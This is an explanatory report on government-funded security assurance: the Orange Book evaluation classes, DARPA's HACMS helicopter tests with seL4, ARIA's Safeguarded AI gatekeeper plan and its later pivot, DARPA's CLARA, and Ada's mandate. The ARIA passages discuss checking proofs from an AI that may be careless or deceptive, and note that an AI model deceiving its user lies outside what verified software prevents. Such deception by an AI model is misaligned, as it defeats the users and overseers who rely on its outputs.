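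Mandatory access control adds rules that users cannot change. The system labels every file with a classification and every user with a clearance. Users cannot read files labelled above their clearance, and a program that is reading a file cannot write to one with a lower label. The tampered editor can still read the Top Secret list, but the rule about writing stops it from copying the list to a file that people without Top Secret clearance can read.

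A tampered program might still leak information indirectly. If opening a shared file stops others from changing it, the program can open and close the file in a pattern, like Morse code, that an accomplice without clearance can detect. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that designers found it impractical to eliminate these covert channels and settled for making them slow.

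### The classes from D to A1

The Orange Book had seven classes. From C1 upwards, each class kept the requirements of the one below and added more. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, lists the systems that he and his co-authors used as examples in their first draft, in 1982:

| Class | What it added | Example in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing (the product had failed to reach a higher class) | None |
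| C1 | Logins and discretionary access control | Unix |
| C2 | A log of each user's actions, and no access to data left over from other users | RACF and ACF2, security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control for a defined set of users and files | A modified Honeywell mainframe system |
| B2 | Mandatory control over everything in the system, a formal model of the security policy, and a search for covert channels | Multics, a time-sharing system developed with ARPA money |
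| B3 | A security core simple enough to analyse and test thoroughly | A planned redesign of Multics |
| A1 | Proof that the design obeys the security policy | SCOMP, a Honeywell communications computer |
| A2 (dropped) | Proof that the source code matches the design | None |

A1 required no more security features than B3. Developers of an A1 system had to write a precise specification of the design and prove that it obeyed the policy, but they did not have to prove that the program followed the design. Suppose the design says that the system checks a user's clearance whenever she opens a file, and a proof shows that this check is enough to enforce the policy. If a programmer forgets the check in one routine, the proof is still valid even though the computer is insecure.

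Class A2 would have closed this gap, but it was removed in early 1983 because it was beyond the state of the art. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate that a specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and that fewer than 200 people had the skills. At that rate, proving SCOMP's security core of about 10,000 lines would have taken one specialist roughly 7 to 20 years. Proofs of code on that scale came only with later publicly funded projects.

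Experts disagreed about whether it was worth proving only the design. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, called the practice a "travesty of mathematical proof" because it left the running program unchecked. Peter Neumann, who had worked on a government-funded attempt to build a provably secure operating system, thought proof was most useful for finding design mistakes. He also pointed out that manufacturers changed their products too quickly for anyone to prove everything.

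### The plan for a market

The Air Force had expected to write specifications for secure systems and have contractors build them. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the department's plan so that the government would instead evaluate products that manufacturers sold to everyone. Special-purpose military computers were expensive to maintain, and few people understood them once their developers had moved on.

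In 1981 the Department of Defense set up a Computer Security Center inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. The Center evaluated products for free and published their ratings, which manufacturers could use in advertising. The department also meant the ratings to serve as a basis for purchasing requirements (Department of Defense, 1985). Purchasing officers, who could not be expected to compare security designs, could ask for "B2 or better" instead.

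Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes the path that the Center expected manufacturers to follow. They would first submit existing products for a C2 rating, then add mandatory controls to reach B1, which the Center's staff called "training wheels", and then build systems for B2 and above. The Center assumed that businesses would also want mandatory controls, so commercial sales would help pay for the work. Lipner had reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later managed an attempt by Digital Equipment, a large computer manufacturer, to build an A1 system.

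### What manufacturers built

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had earned a rating of B2 or above. The Center had completed twelve evaluations at C2 and had rated three products at B1. Lipner reports 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, 60 of them at C2 or B1 and only 15 at B2 or above. Buyers had fewer products to choose from than these totals suggest, because the totals include several versions of some products.

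The high-security systems sold badly. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never recovered its costs. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, so the company dropped the formal proof. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a kind of Unix for personal computers, but stopped selling it and gave it to a consulting company that Walker had founded.

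Digital Equipment conceived its A1 system in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984, but did not begin full field tests until late 1989. By then the hardware was slow for its price, and customers were moving from shared machines to individual workstations. The system also could not connect to Ethernet, the usual technology for local networks. Lipner cancelled it in 1990 because he did not expect enough sales.

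### "C2 by '92"

In July 1987 the government tried to create demand by setting a deadline. NTISSC, a committee responsible for the security of government information systems, issued the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), which gave federal agencies and their contractors five years to provide C2 protection. The policy applied to any computer holding classified or sensitive information that some of its users were not authorised to see. The Center promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92".

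The C2 policy applied to the computers that agencies were already running, unlike the OSI purchasing rule. Agencies could exempt a system if improving it would cost too much, make no technical sense or interfere with operations, but an official had to give the reasons in writing.

Evaluations rose from about three a year between 1984 and 1990 to almost nine a year between 1991 and 1995. They peaked at 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline. Lipner thinks the policy worked, partly because most manufacturers submitted their standard operating systems for C2, so it became hard for an agency to buy one that had not been evaluated.

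A C2 rating could mean little in practice, however, because it applied only to the configuration the evaluators had examined. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) notes that none of the computers rated by then included network software. Adding that software, which many agencies would need, voided the rating. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT still applied only to a machine with no network connection and its floppy drive disabled.

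### Why evaluations were slow and disputed

The first surprise came in 1984, when IBM's RACF received only a C1 rating, although the 1982 draft had used it as an example of C2. Lipner recalls that RACF did not prevent new files from containing data left over from deleted ones, because IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the computer too much. Schaefer instead blames a feature that let customers switch off the log of users' actions.

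Schaefer says that the Orange Book's writers often gave different answers when evaluators asked them what a term meant. The Center therefore began to treat its decisions as precedents. Each decision took between weeks and years, and manufacturers could not safely settle a design while they waited. The decisions also tended to add requirements rather than clarify existing ones. Some evaluations took so long that the hardware became obsolete and the manufacturer gave up.

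Each class was a fixed set of requirements, so a system that lacked one feature could get a low rating even if it offered high assurance. Two candidates for A1 divided a computer into virtual machines that could each serve several people. Their security cores could keep the virtual machines separate but could not distinguish between people using the same one. Even the C classes required systems to distinguish individual users, and Schaefer writes that both candidates would therefore have received a D, despite meeting A1's requirements for architecture and proof.

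Documentation also added to costs. The Orange Book required only brief design documents at C2 and B1, but evaluators insisted on more because they could not otherwise understand the products. Manufacturers hired staff or contractors to write the documents. According to Lipner, the documents were written to satisfy the evaluators rather than to guide the developers, so much of this spending did not improve the product.

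### Why few customers wanted the result

Mandatory controls got in the way of ordinary work. If an officer has a Secret message open and wants to answer an unclassified one, the system blocks her reply because it cannot detect whether she would be repeating something secret. The Naval Research Laboratory tried to apply the rules to military messages and found the resulting system almost unusable.

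Designers could exempt certain programs, and sometimes had to. A program that prints documents of every classification, for example, has to handle unclassified files after Top Secret ones. But each exemption weakened the mathematical guarantee and gave evaluators another program to check. Schaefer recalls that he and his colleagues could not persuade the Center's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product on its list.

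Businesses had less reason than the military to accept the inconvenience. Banks worried more about unauthorised changes to their records than about disclosure. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of a 1991 study, adds that corporate security staff spent most of their time on employees who misused their legitimate access. In a typical case, a clerk with access to billing records reduced customers' bills for a fee. Secrecy labels would not have prevented this, but a good log might have exposed it.

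Government buyers were also less committed than the criteria implied. The National Academies examined 30 federal requests for proposals from 1989 and found that only 13 required compliance with standards from the Center or NIST. Five had no security requirements. A purchasing officer refused to let the Air Force ask for a B2 system because only Multics qualified, which he considered anticompetitive. So the first manufacturer to reach a high class could find that agencies were not allowed to require it. Several other agencies demanded A1 when B1 would have been enough, and at least one demanded A2, which did not exist.

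Export controls further reduced the potential market. Manufacturers needed government approval for each foreign sale of a system rated B3 or above. Officials had granted every application over the previous three years, but the delay and uncertainty deterred companies that often earned half their revenue abroad.

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe these problems as a vicious circle. Proof and evaluation made secure systems expensive and late, so buyers chose cheaper and newer products, and the few remaining sales had to cover all the costs. Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to change how manufacturers built their products. He may be right, but the government never tested this by firmly committing to buy. Unlike the Navy, which had paid for its submarine reactors and used them, the Defense Department asked manufacturers to invest in high-security computers and then often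 bought other products.

### Security under attack

In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to demonstrate security flaws in commercial products. Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones. This is strong evidence against the kind of evaluation most products went through. Schaefer maintains that the architecture required at B2 and above can resist whole categories of attack, but the market for such products failed, and too few people used them to provide much evidence either way.

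The Orange Book more plausibly raised minimum standards. In 1980 most commercial computers had no security features, but individual logins, file permissions and logs of users' actions later became standard. Lipner considers it an open question whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. Companies were already selling access-control software for IBM mainframes in the 1970s, and Unix had file permissions before the Orange Book existed, so it is hard to credit the C2 policy with starting the trend. The policy probably sped it up by giving manufacturers a reason to include the whole set. By 1990 IBM was even planning to bring its main operating systems up to B1, although few commercial customers wanted mandatory controls.

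Mandatory access control eventually reached a mass market, but for a different purpose. In 2000 the NSA released SELinux, which adds such controls to the Linux operating system, and Android phones have enforced its rules throughout the system since 2014. On a phone, the rules mainly limit the damage a faulty or malicious program can do. They do not separate Secret files from Top Secret ones, and users rarely notice them.

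### The Common Criteria

The Center evaluated only American companies' products, so other countries set up their own schemes. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain drafted joint criteria in 1990 that rated features and assurance separately. A simple device that lets data flow in only one direction could then earn a high assurance rating without the many other features A1 required.

Schaefer thinks this flexibility was a mistake, because buyers can't easily compare products that meet different combinations of requirements. The National Research Council considered the fixed classes too rigid. It gave the example of LOCK, a government-funded system that was designed to exceed A1 but could not be rated any higher.

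Manufacturers that sold in both America and Europe often had to pay for two evaluations. In 1999 an international agreement replaced both schemes with the Common Criteria. Seventeen countries were carrying out evaluations under it by 2015, and another nine accepted the results. Lipner counts this cooperation as a lasting benefit of the Orange Book, although he judges that the book's costs exceeded its benefits.

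The early evaluations still involved extensive design documents and frequent disputes over interpretation. From about 2005, some member countries began to doubt that the process worked, and the members eventually concluded that examining products in detail had brought no benefit. They chose instead to specify security features narrowly and test whether those features worked. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the Orange Book's main purpose, did not improve security enough to justify their cost. The narrower tests are quicker and more consistent, but they provide little assurance against flaws the testers did not think to look for.

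## Machine-checked software: DARPA's HACMS and ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Orange Book never required proof of a system's source code. In July 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for the core of an operating system. DARPA later paid engineers to build that core into drones and a helicopter, and hired hackers to attack them. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) now hopes that AI can write proofs quickly enough to protect much more software.

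### How a checker can accept a proof from anyone

Suppose a drone's software has to limit its height. A short function takes the height that the pilot requests, in whole metres, and returns the height that the drone will aim for:

- If the request is below 0, return 0.
- If it is above 120, return 120.
- Otherwise, return the request unchanged.

The specification requires the result to lie between 0 and 120 and a request already in that range to come back unchanged. A typical computer would store the request as one of about 4.3 billion numbers. Testing them all would be barely feasible, but a function with two such inputs would have 18 quintillion combinations.

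A proof covers all requests by dividing them into three cases. For a request below 0 the function returns 0, and for one above 120 it returns 120, so both results are within the limits. Any other request is already within the limits, and the function returns it unchanged. Every whole number falls into one of these cases, so the function meets its specification for all inputs.

For a computer to check this, whoever writes the proof must write each step in a formal language and name the logical rule behind it. The checker is a program that uses a small set of rules to test whether each step follows from the earlier ones. If the programmer had left out the first line of the function, it would return −5 for a request of −5, and the proof would have to show that −5 is at least 0. No rule allows that step, so the checker would reject the proof.

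Finding a proof can take years of trial and error, but checking one is mechanical and doesn't depend on who wrote it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, concludes that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". An AI system may be careless or even deceptive, but its proof still has to pass the checker. People do have to trust the checker, so its designers keep it small enough for experts to examine closely. ARIA expects AI systems searching for proofs to find any flaws in the checkers, so it also wants to fund proofs that the checkers are sound.

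### What a proof leaves open

The drone could still fly too high, or not fly at all. If the specification had included only the limits, a function that always returned 0 would have satisfied it and kept the drone on the ground. The proof also assumes that the numbers represent what the programmer thinks they do. If the drone measures height from its take-off point and then crosses a valley, a reading of 120 metres may correspond to 300 metres above the ground. Faulty hardware can also corrupt a correct result. Computers store 100 as 01100100, and a fault that flips the leftmost digit turns it into 228.

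Errors of this kind have turned up in practice. CompCert, a compiler from the French research institute INRIA, translates source code into processor instructions and comes with a proof that the translation is faithful. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how other researchers tested many compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, in a part that the proof did not cover and in the description of the hardware, which the proof assumed was correct. The testers spent about six years of processor time on CompCert without finding the wrong translations that they had found in every other compiler.

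### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system controls the hardware and each program's access to memory. An attacker who takes over the kernel can bypass nearly all other protections on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, far too many to prove correct. The team at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian research centre, instead wrote a very small kernel called seL4, which does little more than keep programs apart and let them exchange messages where the designer has allowed it.

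Heiser, who helped create the kernel, reports in *seL4* (2026) that the initial proof covered 8,500 lines of code, ran to 200,000 lines and took 11 person-years. That is three to four lines of code per person per working day, no faster than the two to six lines that experts estimated in the Orange Book's time. Much of the advance came from choosing to verify something small that many systems could reuse. Heiser also reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work.

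The team proved that the kernel does only what its specification allows. Later proofs showed that the kernel can stop one program from reading or changing another's data without permission, and that the instructions the processor runs match the source code. The proofs do not cover the code that starts the machine, faults in the hardware, or secrets that leak through the timing of operations. They also apply only when the kernel uses a single processor core.

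Recent repairs show why these exceptions matter. In July 2026 the developers fixed a possible crash on older Arm processors. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes the release as focused on validating assumptions and improving checks in unverified code. AI had made bugs in seL4 easier to find, but the audit for the next version covered the code that the proofs leave out. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting several of the problems the developers fixed.

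### Hackers aboard a helicopter

The computer scientist Kathleen Fisher started DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which aimed to build vehicles that remote attackers could not take over. She and her colleagues write that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme. The researchers tried each technique on a vehicle with open designs, such as a hobbyist's quadcopter, and experts then applied it to a restricted counterpart, such as Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter.

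HACMS had three 18-month phases. At the end of each, the researchers had to hand working vehicles to a "Red Team" of professional hackers, who checked that the vehicles still did their jobs and then tried to break into them. The researchers could not satisfy DARPA with documents alone, whereas manufacturers sometimes could under the Orange Book.

In the first phase, the researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that the code was free of memory errors, which hackers often exploit, and that the quadcopter would ignore any message without valid credentials. They also proved that it would eventually act on every valid message that reached it, though an enemy could still jam the radio.

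In the second phase they put seL4 on the computer that handled communications and the camera. Boeing's engineers did most of this work on the helicopter themselves. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4's developers, compares the process to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. The engineers first ran all the existing software in a single compartment on top of seL4, which added no security by itself. They then split it into several compartments with limited communication between them and rewrote the most critical parts. The camera software stayed as it was, on an ordinary Linux system that everyone expected to have flaws.

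| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | Six weeks with the vehicles, their source code and their documents | They took over the quadcopter in flight and could have crashed or diverted the helicopter |
| After phase 1 | Six weeks with the quadcopter's new code and documents | They found no way in |
| After phase 2 | Six weeks with both vehicles, plus full control of the camera's compartment | They could wreck the camera software but could not get out of its compartment |
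| February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick aboard the helicopter in flight | They compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course safely |
| DEF CON, 2021 | A public challenge to steal the quadcopter at a hackers' conference | Nobody succeeded |

A safety pilot was aboard the helicopter in February 2017 and did not touch the controls. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports that two test pilots were on board during the attack. Either way, DARPA was confident enough in the software to risk lives on it.

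The phase 1 result is weaker evidence for formal proof than it looks, because the original quadcopter had almost no security, and merely adding encryption and checking who sent each command would have stopped some attacks. The phase 2 test is stronger evidence. The attackers started inside the vehicle, where checking incoming messages could not keep them out, and they failed to cross the barrier that the seL4 team had formally verified.

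DARPA goes too far when it writes that proving software correct "implies someone cannot hack it". The programme assumed that the hardware worked and ruled out attackers with physical access, although the last phase included sabotage during maintenance. Much of the new code was in a language that prevents memory errors but does not guarantee that a program behaves correctly. seL4's developers also acknowledge that nobody had proved the whole vehicle secure. They had proofs about the kernel and some of the connections, and an informal argument for the rest.

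### Who uses it now

seL4 became open source in 2014, and its users now include some who have nothing to do with DARPA. The Chinese carmaker NIO has put it in electric cars since 2024. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists a voice system that air traffic and maritime controllers use to talk to pilots and ships' captains. Heiser adds that it protects national security systems, and DARPA has applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks.

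This is still a small share of the world's critical software. seL4 leaves out everything a kernel can do without, including a file system, networking and device drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" and says that most successful projects so far either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of his university. Newer systems built on top of seL4, including one that his group gives away, are meant to remove the need for such expertise.

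Fisher and colleagues had hoped that military agencies would start to require proofs of correctness, that companies would acquire the skills to win those contracts, and that the same companies would then make safer pacemakers and insulin pumps. The Orange Book's planners had counted on a similar spillover into civilian products. According to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, Congress responded to HACMS by directing the Defense Department to study formal methods, which is far short of requiring them in procurement. In 2025 DARPA wrote that the complexity of formal methods had until recently kept most of the defence industry from adopting them.

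DARPA deserves only part of the credit for what has lasted. The seL4 kernel and its main proof existed before HACMS, so no DARPA requirement produced them. HACMS showed that engineers without a background in proof could fit the kernel into an existing aircraft, and it paid for tools that made this easier. NIO's use of seL4 suggests that the technology can spread beyond DARPA's control, although DARPA still funds work to extend the proofs to new versions of the kernel.

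### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, was more ambitious. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". For example, an AI system might propose a schedule for the power stations on an electricity grid, along with a proof that the risk of a blackout stayed below an agreed limit, according to a mathematical model of the grid. The gatekeeper would check the proofs and let through only schedules whose proofs passed.

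ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for this, and had paid applicants to prepare full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the award. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had not considered cancelling until a colleague suggested it. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that ordinary commercial development would soon produce many of the capabilities the award was meant to fund. He also thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant.

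The £18 million went into tools for modelling and proof instead. In May 2026, Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* suggests one reason in a remark about the programme's applications. The agency started from the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and it now considers that hypothesis false. A gatekeeper protects the public only if people can't easily get the same abilities without going through it. ARPA could disconnect any site that refused to adopt TCP/IP in 1983, but ARIA has no such control over the companies that build powerful AI.

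The new plan is easier to carry out but covers less of the original danger. Verified software can resist an attacker who uses AI to look for bugs, but it does not stop an AI model from deceiving its user or explaining how to make a weapon. ARIA still intends its tools to support controllers and decision systems with safety guarantees, but only in areas where an operator chooses to use them.

### The 2026 cybersecurity call

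Work on the tools is open source or permissively licensed by default, and the tools should let many AI agents write and check proofs in parallel. To test what this makes possible, ARIA offered £20 million in May 2026 for formally verified software in systems where a break-in would do the most harm. It planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams", at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent Red Team. The Blue Teams would build and prove a component in six weeks, the Red Team would attack it for a week, and all the teams would spend another week choosing a harder target. The cycle would repeat until November 2027. Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive after the November decision, had organised HACMS around a slower version of the same contest.

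The call requires teams to publish all specifications and proofs, because outsiders can't trust a proof they can't inspect. Teams may keep ownership of the software, but if they take no steps towards selling or deploying it within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require them to open it up. This second condition is meant to keep the software from ending up like many Orange Book systems, which worked but had few users.

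One of ARIA's suggested targets is a program that manages access for WireGuard, widely used software for encrypted connections. A company that uses WireGuard needs such a program to decide which devices may connect to which, and to cut off a device when an employee leaves. A team could prove that the program never lets an unauthorised device in. The proof would assume that the company had identified its staff correctly, so a fraudster who talked the help desk into issuing him an account would count as authorised. ARIA estimates that attacks that involve neither such deception nor tampering with suppliers account for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks.

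ARIA cites a 2025 test with 12,504 specifications in three programming languages as evidence that AI can do this work. Off-the-shelf models wrote a program and a valid proof for 82 percent of the tasks in the easiest language and 27 percent in the hardest. Current models would probably do better. But the models were given the specifications, and writing them is much of the difficulty in a real project. Ammann expects people to shift their attention to specifications, since those are the part they have to read and understand even when AI has done everything else.

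ARIA had planned to notify the winners by the end of July 2026 and start work on 1 September. In early December it had not announced any winners and was accepting further Blue Team applications for quarterly review. So there are no results to compare with the helicopter's.

### CLARA: proof inside the model

While ARIA leaves the AI untrusted and checks what it produces, DARPA is trying to change how the AI itself works. According to DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), developers usually attach an external logical reasoning program to a language model, which gives only weak assurance. The agency wants researchers to build the logic into the model, so that it is part of both training and use.

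DARPA defines assurance more strictly than usual in its CLARA program. The solicitation, as quoted in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), defines it as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated proofs and vetted pieces of logic, so a proof that only a machine could follow would not be enough. In the first phase, each team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of logical reasoning. Every output must be verifiable, and the system may not make more errors than the best existing one.

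In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, the programme manager, Grosof (2026), gives the example of a targeting system that must not aim too close to a school bus. Suppose the rule forbids strikes within 200 metres of a school bus, and the sensors report one 150 metres from the target. The system can then prove that the rule forbids the strike, and an officer with no training in logic can follow the reasoning. But if the neural network that reads the camera images mistakes the bus for a lorry, the system may prove just as validly that the strike is allowed. DARPA's answer is for the system to attach probabilities to its conclusions and show how far to trust those probabilities. That would help an officer if the network had low confidence in its classification, but not if it misclassified the bus with high confidence.

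The agency also told applicants that they should make the software and algorithms they develop open source, and referred them to the solicitation for the licensing terms. For data, it stated only a very strong preference for openness. Each team can receive up to $2 million over two years, and DARPA (2026) moved the planned start to 22 June 2026. This funding is small compared with the cost of training a leading AI model, so CLARA can at most show developers a method they might later adopt.

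### Proving an AI model safe

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks.

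It would still be hard to prove an AI model safe. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists the four colour theorem among the mathematical results with machine-checked proofs. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement long before anyone could prove it. Nobody has a comparably precise statement of "this model will not harm people". It would have to define harm and describe the people who use the model and how they act on its answers. If that description were wrong, the model could be dangerous despite a flawless proof.

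The model itself is another obstacle. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to prove existing software correct, because it is much easier to write a program and its proof together, making every choice so that the proof will work. A large language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training. No designer can explain what most of them are for, and there is no design to compare them with.

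For smaller networks with a narrow task, ARIA is backing a method that avoids some of this difficulty. For example, if a network controls the voltage on part of an electricity grid, an AI system searches for a formula that measures how far the grid is from its normal state, and then for a proof that this distance keeps shrinking whatever the network does. Checking the formula is easier than finding it, which is hard, and nobody has to understand the network. The guarantee still depends on the model of the grid, but engineers can at least compare that model with measurements.

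Proofs can also cover the ordinary software around a large model. ARIA's call invites proofs that one customer's data cannot leak to another on shared AI computers, and that nobody can secretly alter a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can run a checker on a published proof of a theorem, but a regulator who receives a proof about a company's AI system must also find out whether it concerns the system the company is actually running. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, along with how outsiders could check a proof without the company revealing its secrets.

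## What separates the requirements that lasted from those that did not

Public funders in the six cases wanted very different things, from a network that survives damage to a proof about a drone's software. Interoperable networks have two rows in the table because the government's two attempts at building them ended differently.

| Property required | How the funder acted | Share of early spending or demand | Working version at the time? | Did outsiders want it? | What remains |
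|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivability (Internet protocols) | ARPA paid for the design and for tests | Nearly all | No, ARPA paid for prototypes | They mainly wanted to connect | Routers that keep no record of connections |
| Interoperability (TCP/IP) | ARPA and the NSF made it a condition of access or money | Most, though universities bought their own equipment | Yes | Yes | Almost every computer network |
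| Interoperability (OSI) | Procurement rule | One group of buyers among many | Only in part | Yes, but they could get it from TCP/IP | Very little |
| A compact, reliable reactor (light water) | The Navy paid for development and bought the reactors | Nearly all, for this design | Yes, from 1953 | They wanted a reliable reactor, not a small one | 84 percent of operating power reactors |
| Daily data release (Human Genome Project) | Grant conditions | 90 percent of human sequencing | Nearly, in two laboratories | Users of the data did, but some producers objected | Early release, mostly where funders require it |
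| High assurance (Orange Book) | Free evaluations, published ratings and a deadline for the C2 class | Too little to change how manufacturers worked | A few systems | Rarely | Basic security features, but not the higher classes |
| Proven resistance to attack (HACMS and ARIA) | Research contracts and hired attackers | A tiny share of software spending | Yes for the seL4 kernel, no for ARIA's gatekeeper | Some did | seL4 in specialised products, with ARIA's results still to come |

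The shares are rough estimates. Greenstein (2011), in *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations*, knew of no historian who had calculated how much ARPA spent on the Internet.

### Four conditions for durability

Requirements did better when people could meet them with something that already worked. ARPA had TCP/IP software for common computers before it switched off the old protocol, and the Navy had run a reactor at sea before utilities ordered theirs. Agencies that bought OSI got an unfinished product. The Orange Book fits this pattern less well, because Multics and SCOMP both worked and earned high ratings, but few customers bought them.

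A funder also needed leverage over the people it wanted to influence at the time they were choosing. ARPA could disconnect its contractors from its network, and two funders could have finished sequencing the human genome without anyone else. A federal agency buying a secure computer had no such power over manufacturers. The genome project fits this condition less well, because its funders had as much leverage as any in the table but secured compliance mainly while the project lasted.

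For a property to last after the funder leaves, outsiders have to want the product, but they need not care about the property itself. New networks adopted TCP/IP to reach the existing ones, and there was plenty of demand for such connections. According to Greenstein, researchers who could not get access to ARPA's network started their own in the early 1980s, including Bitnet and CSNET. Light water is the hardest case to explain, because utilities had little use for a small core. They wanted a reactor with a good record, and the small core came with it.

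Requirements were also more likely to last if the resulting property took no further effort to maintain. A light water reactor stays one for its whole life, and a router designed to forward packets without tracking connections keeps doing so. By contrast, a laboratory has to release data every day, and an Orange Book manufacturer had to submit new versions for evaluation. The main exception is the seL4 kernel. Its proof needs more work when the kernel changes, but it has lasted since 2009, partly because DARPA still pays for some of that work.

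### Side effects that nobody demanded

Some of the most durable properties in these cases were never requirements. Weak accountability in the ARPA case and a small safety margin in the Navy case came with the designs that met the requirements.

Side effects of this kind last by default because nobody has to want them, pay for them or check for them, and removing them means changing a design that many people now depend on. Engineers are still trying to add security to the Internet's routing and name system, for example. A required property that hinders users every day, as the Orange Book's mandatory controls did, is much easier to drop.

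The Navy got a reactor that fitted inside a submarine in exchange for the smaller safety margin. Utilities inherited the same margin and got much less in return. The rejected designs also had side effects, such as graphite that can burn, and those might have lasted just as long. A funder can't avoid all side effects, but before a design spreads, it can ask which goals it is ranking last and whether later users will mind.

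### Testing the conditions on Ada

With four conditions and seven rows, a pattern could easily fit by chance. Ada, the Defense Department's programming language, was not used to form the conditions, so it provides a modest test of them.

In 1974 the Defense Department expected to spend more than $3 billion a year developing software. GAO's *Programming Language* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, says that the department's systems used over 300 programming languages or versions of them, which made programs expensive to maintain and hard to move between computers. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) adds that often only the original developer could maintain a system.

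The department decided to replace most of these languages with one. A working group drew up requirements, sent them out for comment and revised them repeatedly. SIGAda's *In Memoriam*, published by an association of Ada users, lists the successive versions as Strawman (April 1975), Woodenman, Tinman, Ironman and Steelman (June 1978).

The Department of Defense's *Requirements for High Order Computer Programming Languages* (1978), known as Steelman, called for a language that would avoid error-prone features and detect as many mistakes as possible automatically. It required that the language never convert one type of data into another unless the programmer asks. Suppose a program stores a drone's height in metres and receives a correction in feet. If the programmer has declared metres and feet as separate types, a compiler for Ada, the language designed to meet these requirements, will reject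 code that adds them until she writes out the conversion. In C, a popular language of the same period, both would typically be plain numbers, and the program would add 30 feet to 100 metres and get 130.

The department examined dozens of existing languages, concluded that none was suitable and paid four contractors for competing designs. It chose the design from Jean Ichbiah's team at Cii-Honeywell Bull and made the language, Ada, a military standard in 1980. In 1983 it required Ada in new mission-critical software, such as the programs in weapons. A 1987 directive extended the rule to the department's other software unless another language was more cost-effective. Congress then passed a similar law, which required Ada "where cost-effective" after 1 June 1991, according to the text Feldman quoted in a 1990 newsgroup post.

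No good compiler existed when Ada became a standard. According to the National Research Council, the early ones arrived several years later and were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. In 1989 GAO looked at 100 of the Defense Department's Ada projects and found that 87 percent were still in planning or development. GAO could identify about $390 million spent on organisations and projects that supported Ada and related methods, but the department had not yet shown that Ada saved money.

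Meanwhile the department was losing its influence over the software industry because the commercial market had grown so fast. It had been a dominant buyer when it planned Ada, but by the mid-1990s it was just a large one. In the commercial market, C and its successor C++ became more attractive as more people used them. Companies that sold software components usually supported C first, and a version for Ada might follow months or years later at a higher price. The National Research Council cites an estimate that Ada accounted for 2 percent of applications in the United States. Six of the country's 53 leading computer science programmes offered courses in it.

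The mandate was also weak inside the department. By 1994 Ada made up a third of the mission-critical code in languages of its generation, and C, which the department had never approved, made up 22 percent. Projects were supposed to get a waiver to use another language, but the armed services had granted only 31 since 1992. Because the services approved most requests, the National Research Council inferred that very few of the projects that avoided Ada had applied. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reports that no Pentagon official had cracked down on these projects. Some other managers feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them, so they used Ada even where it was not cost-effective.

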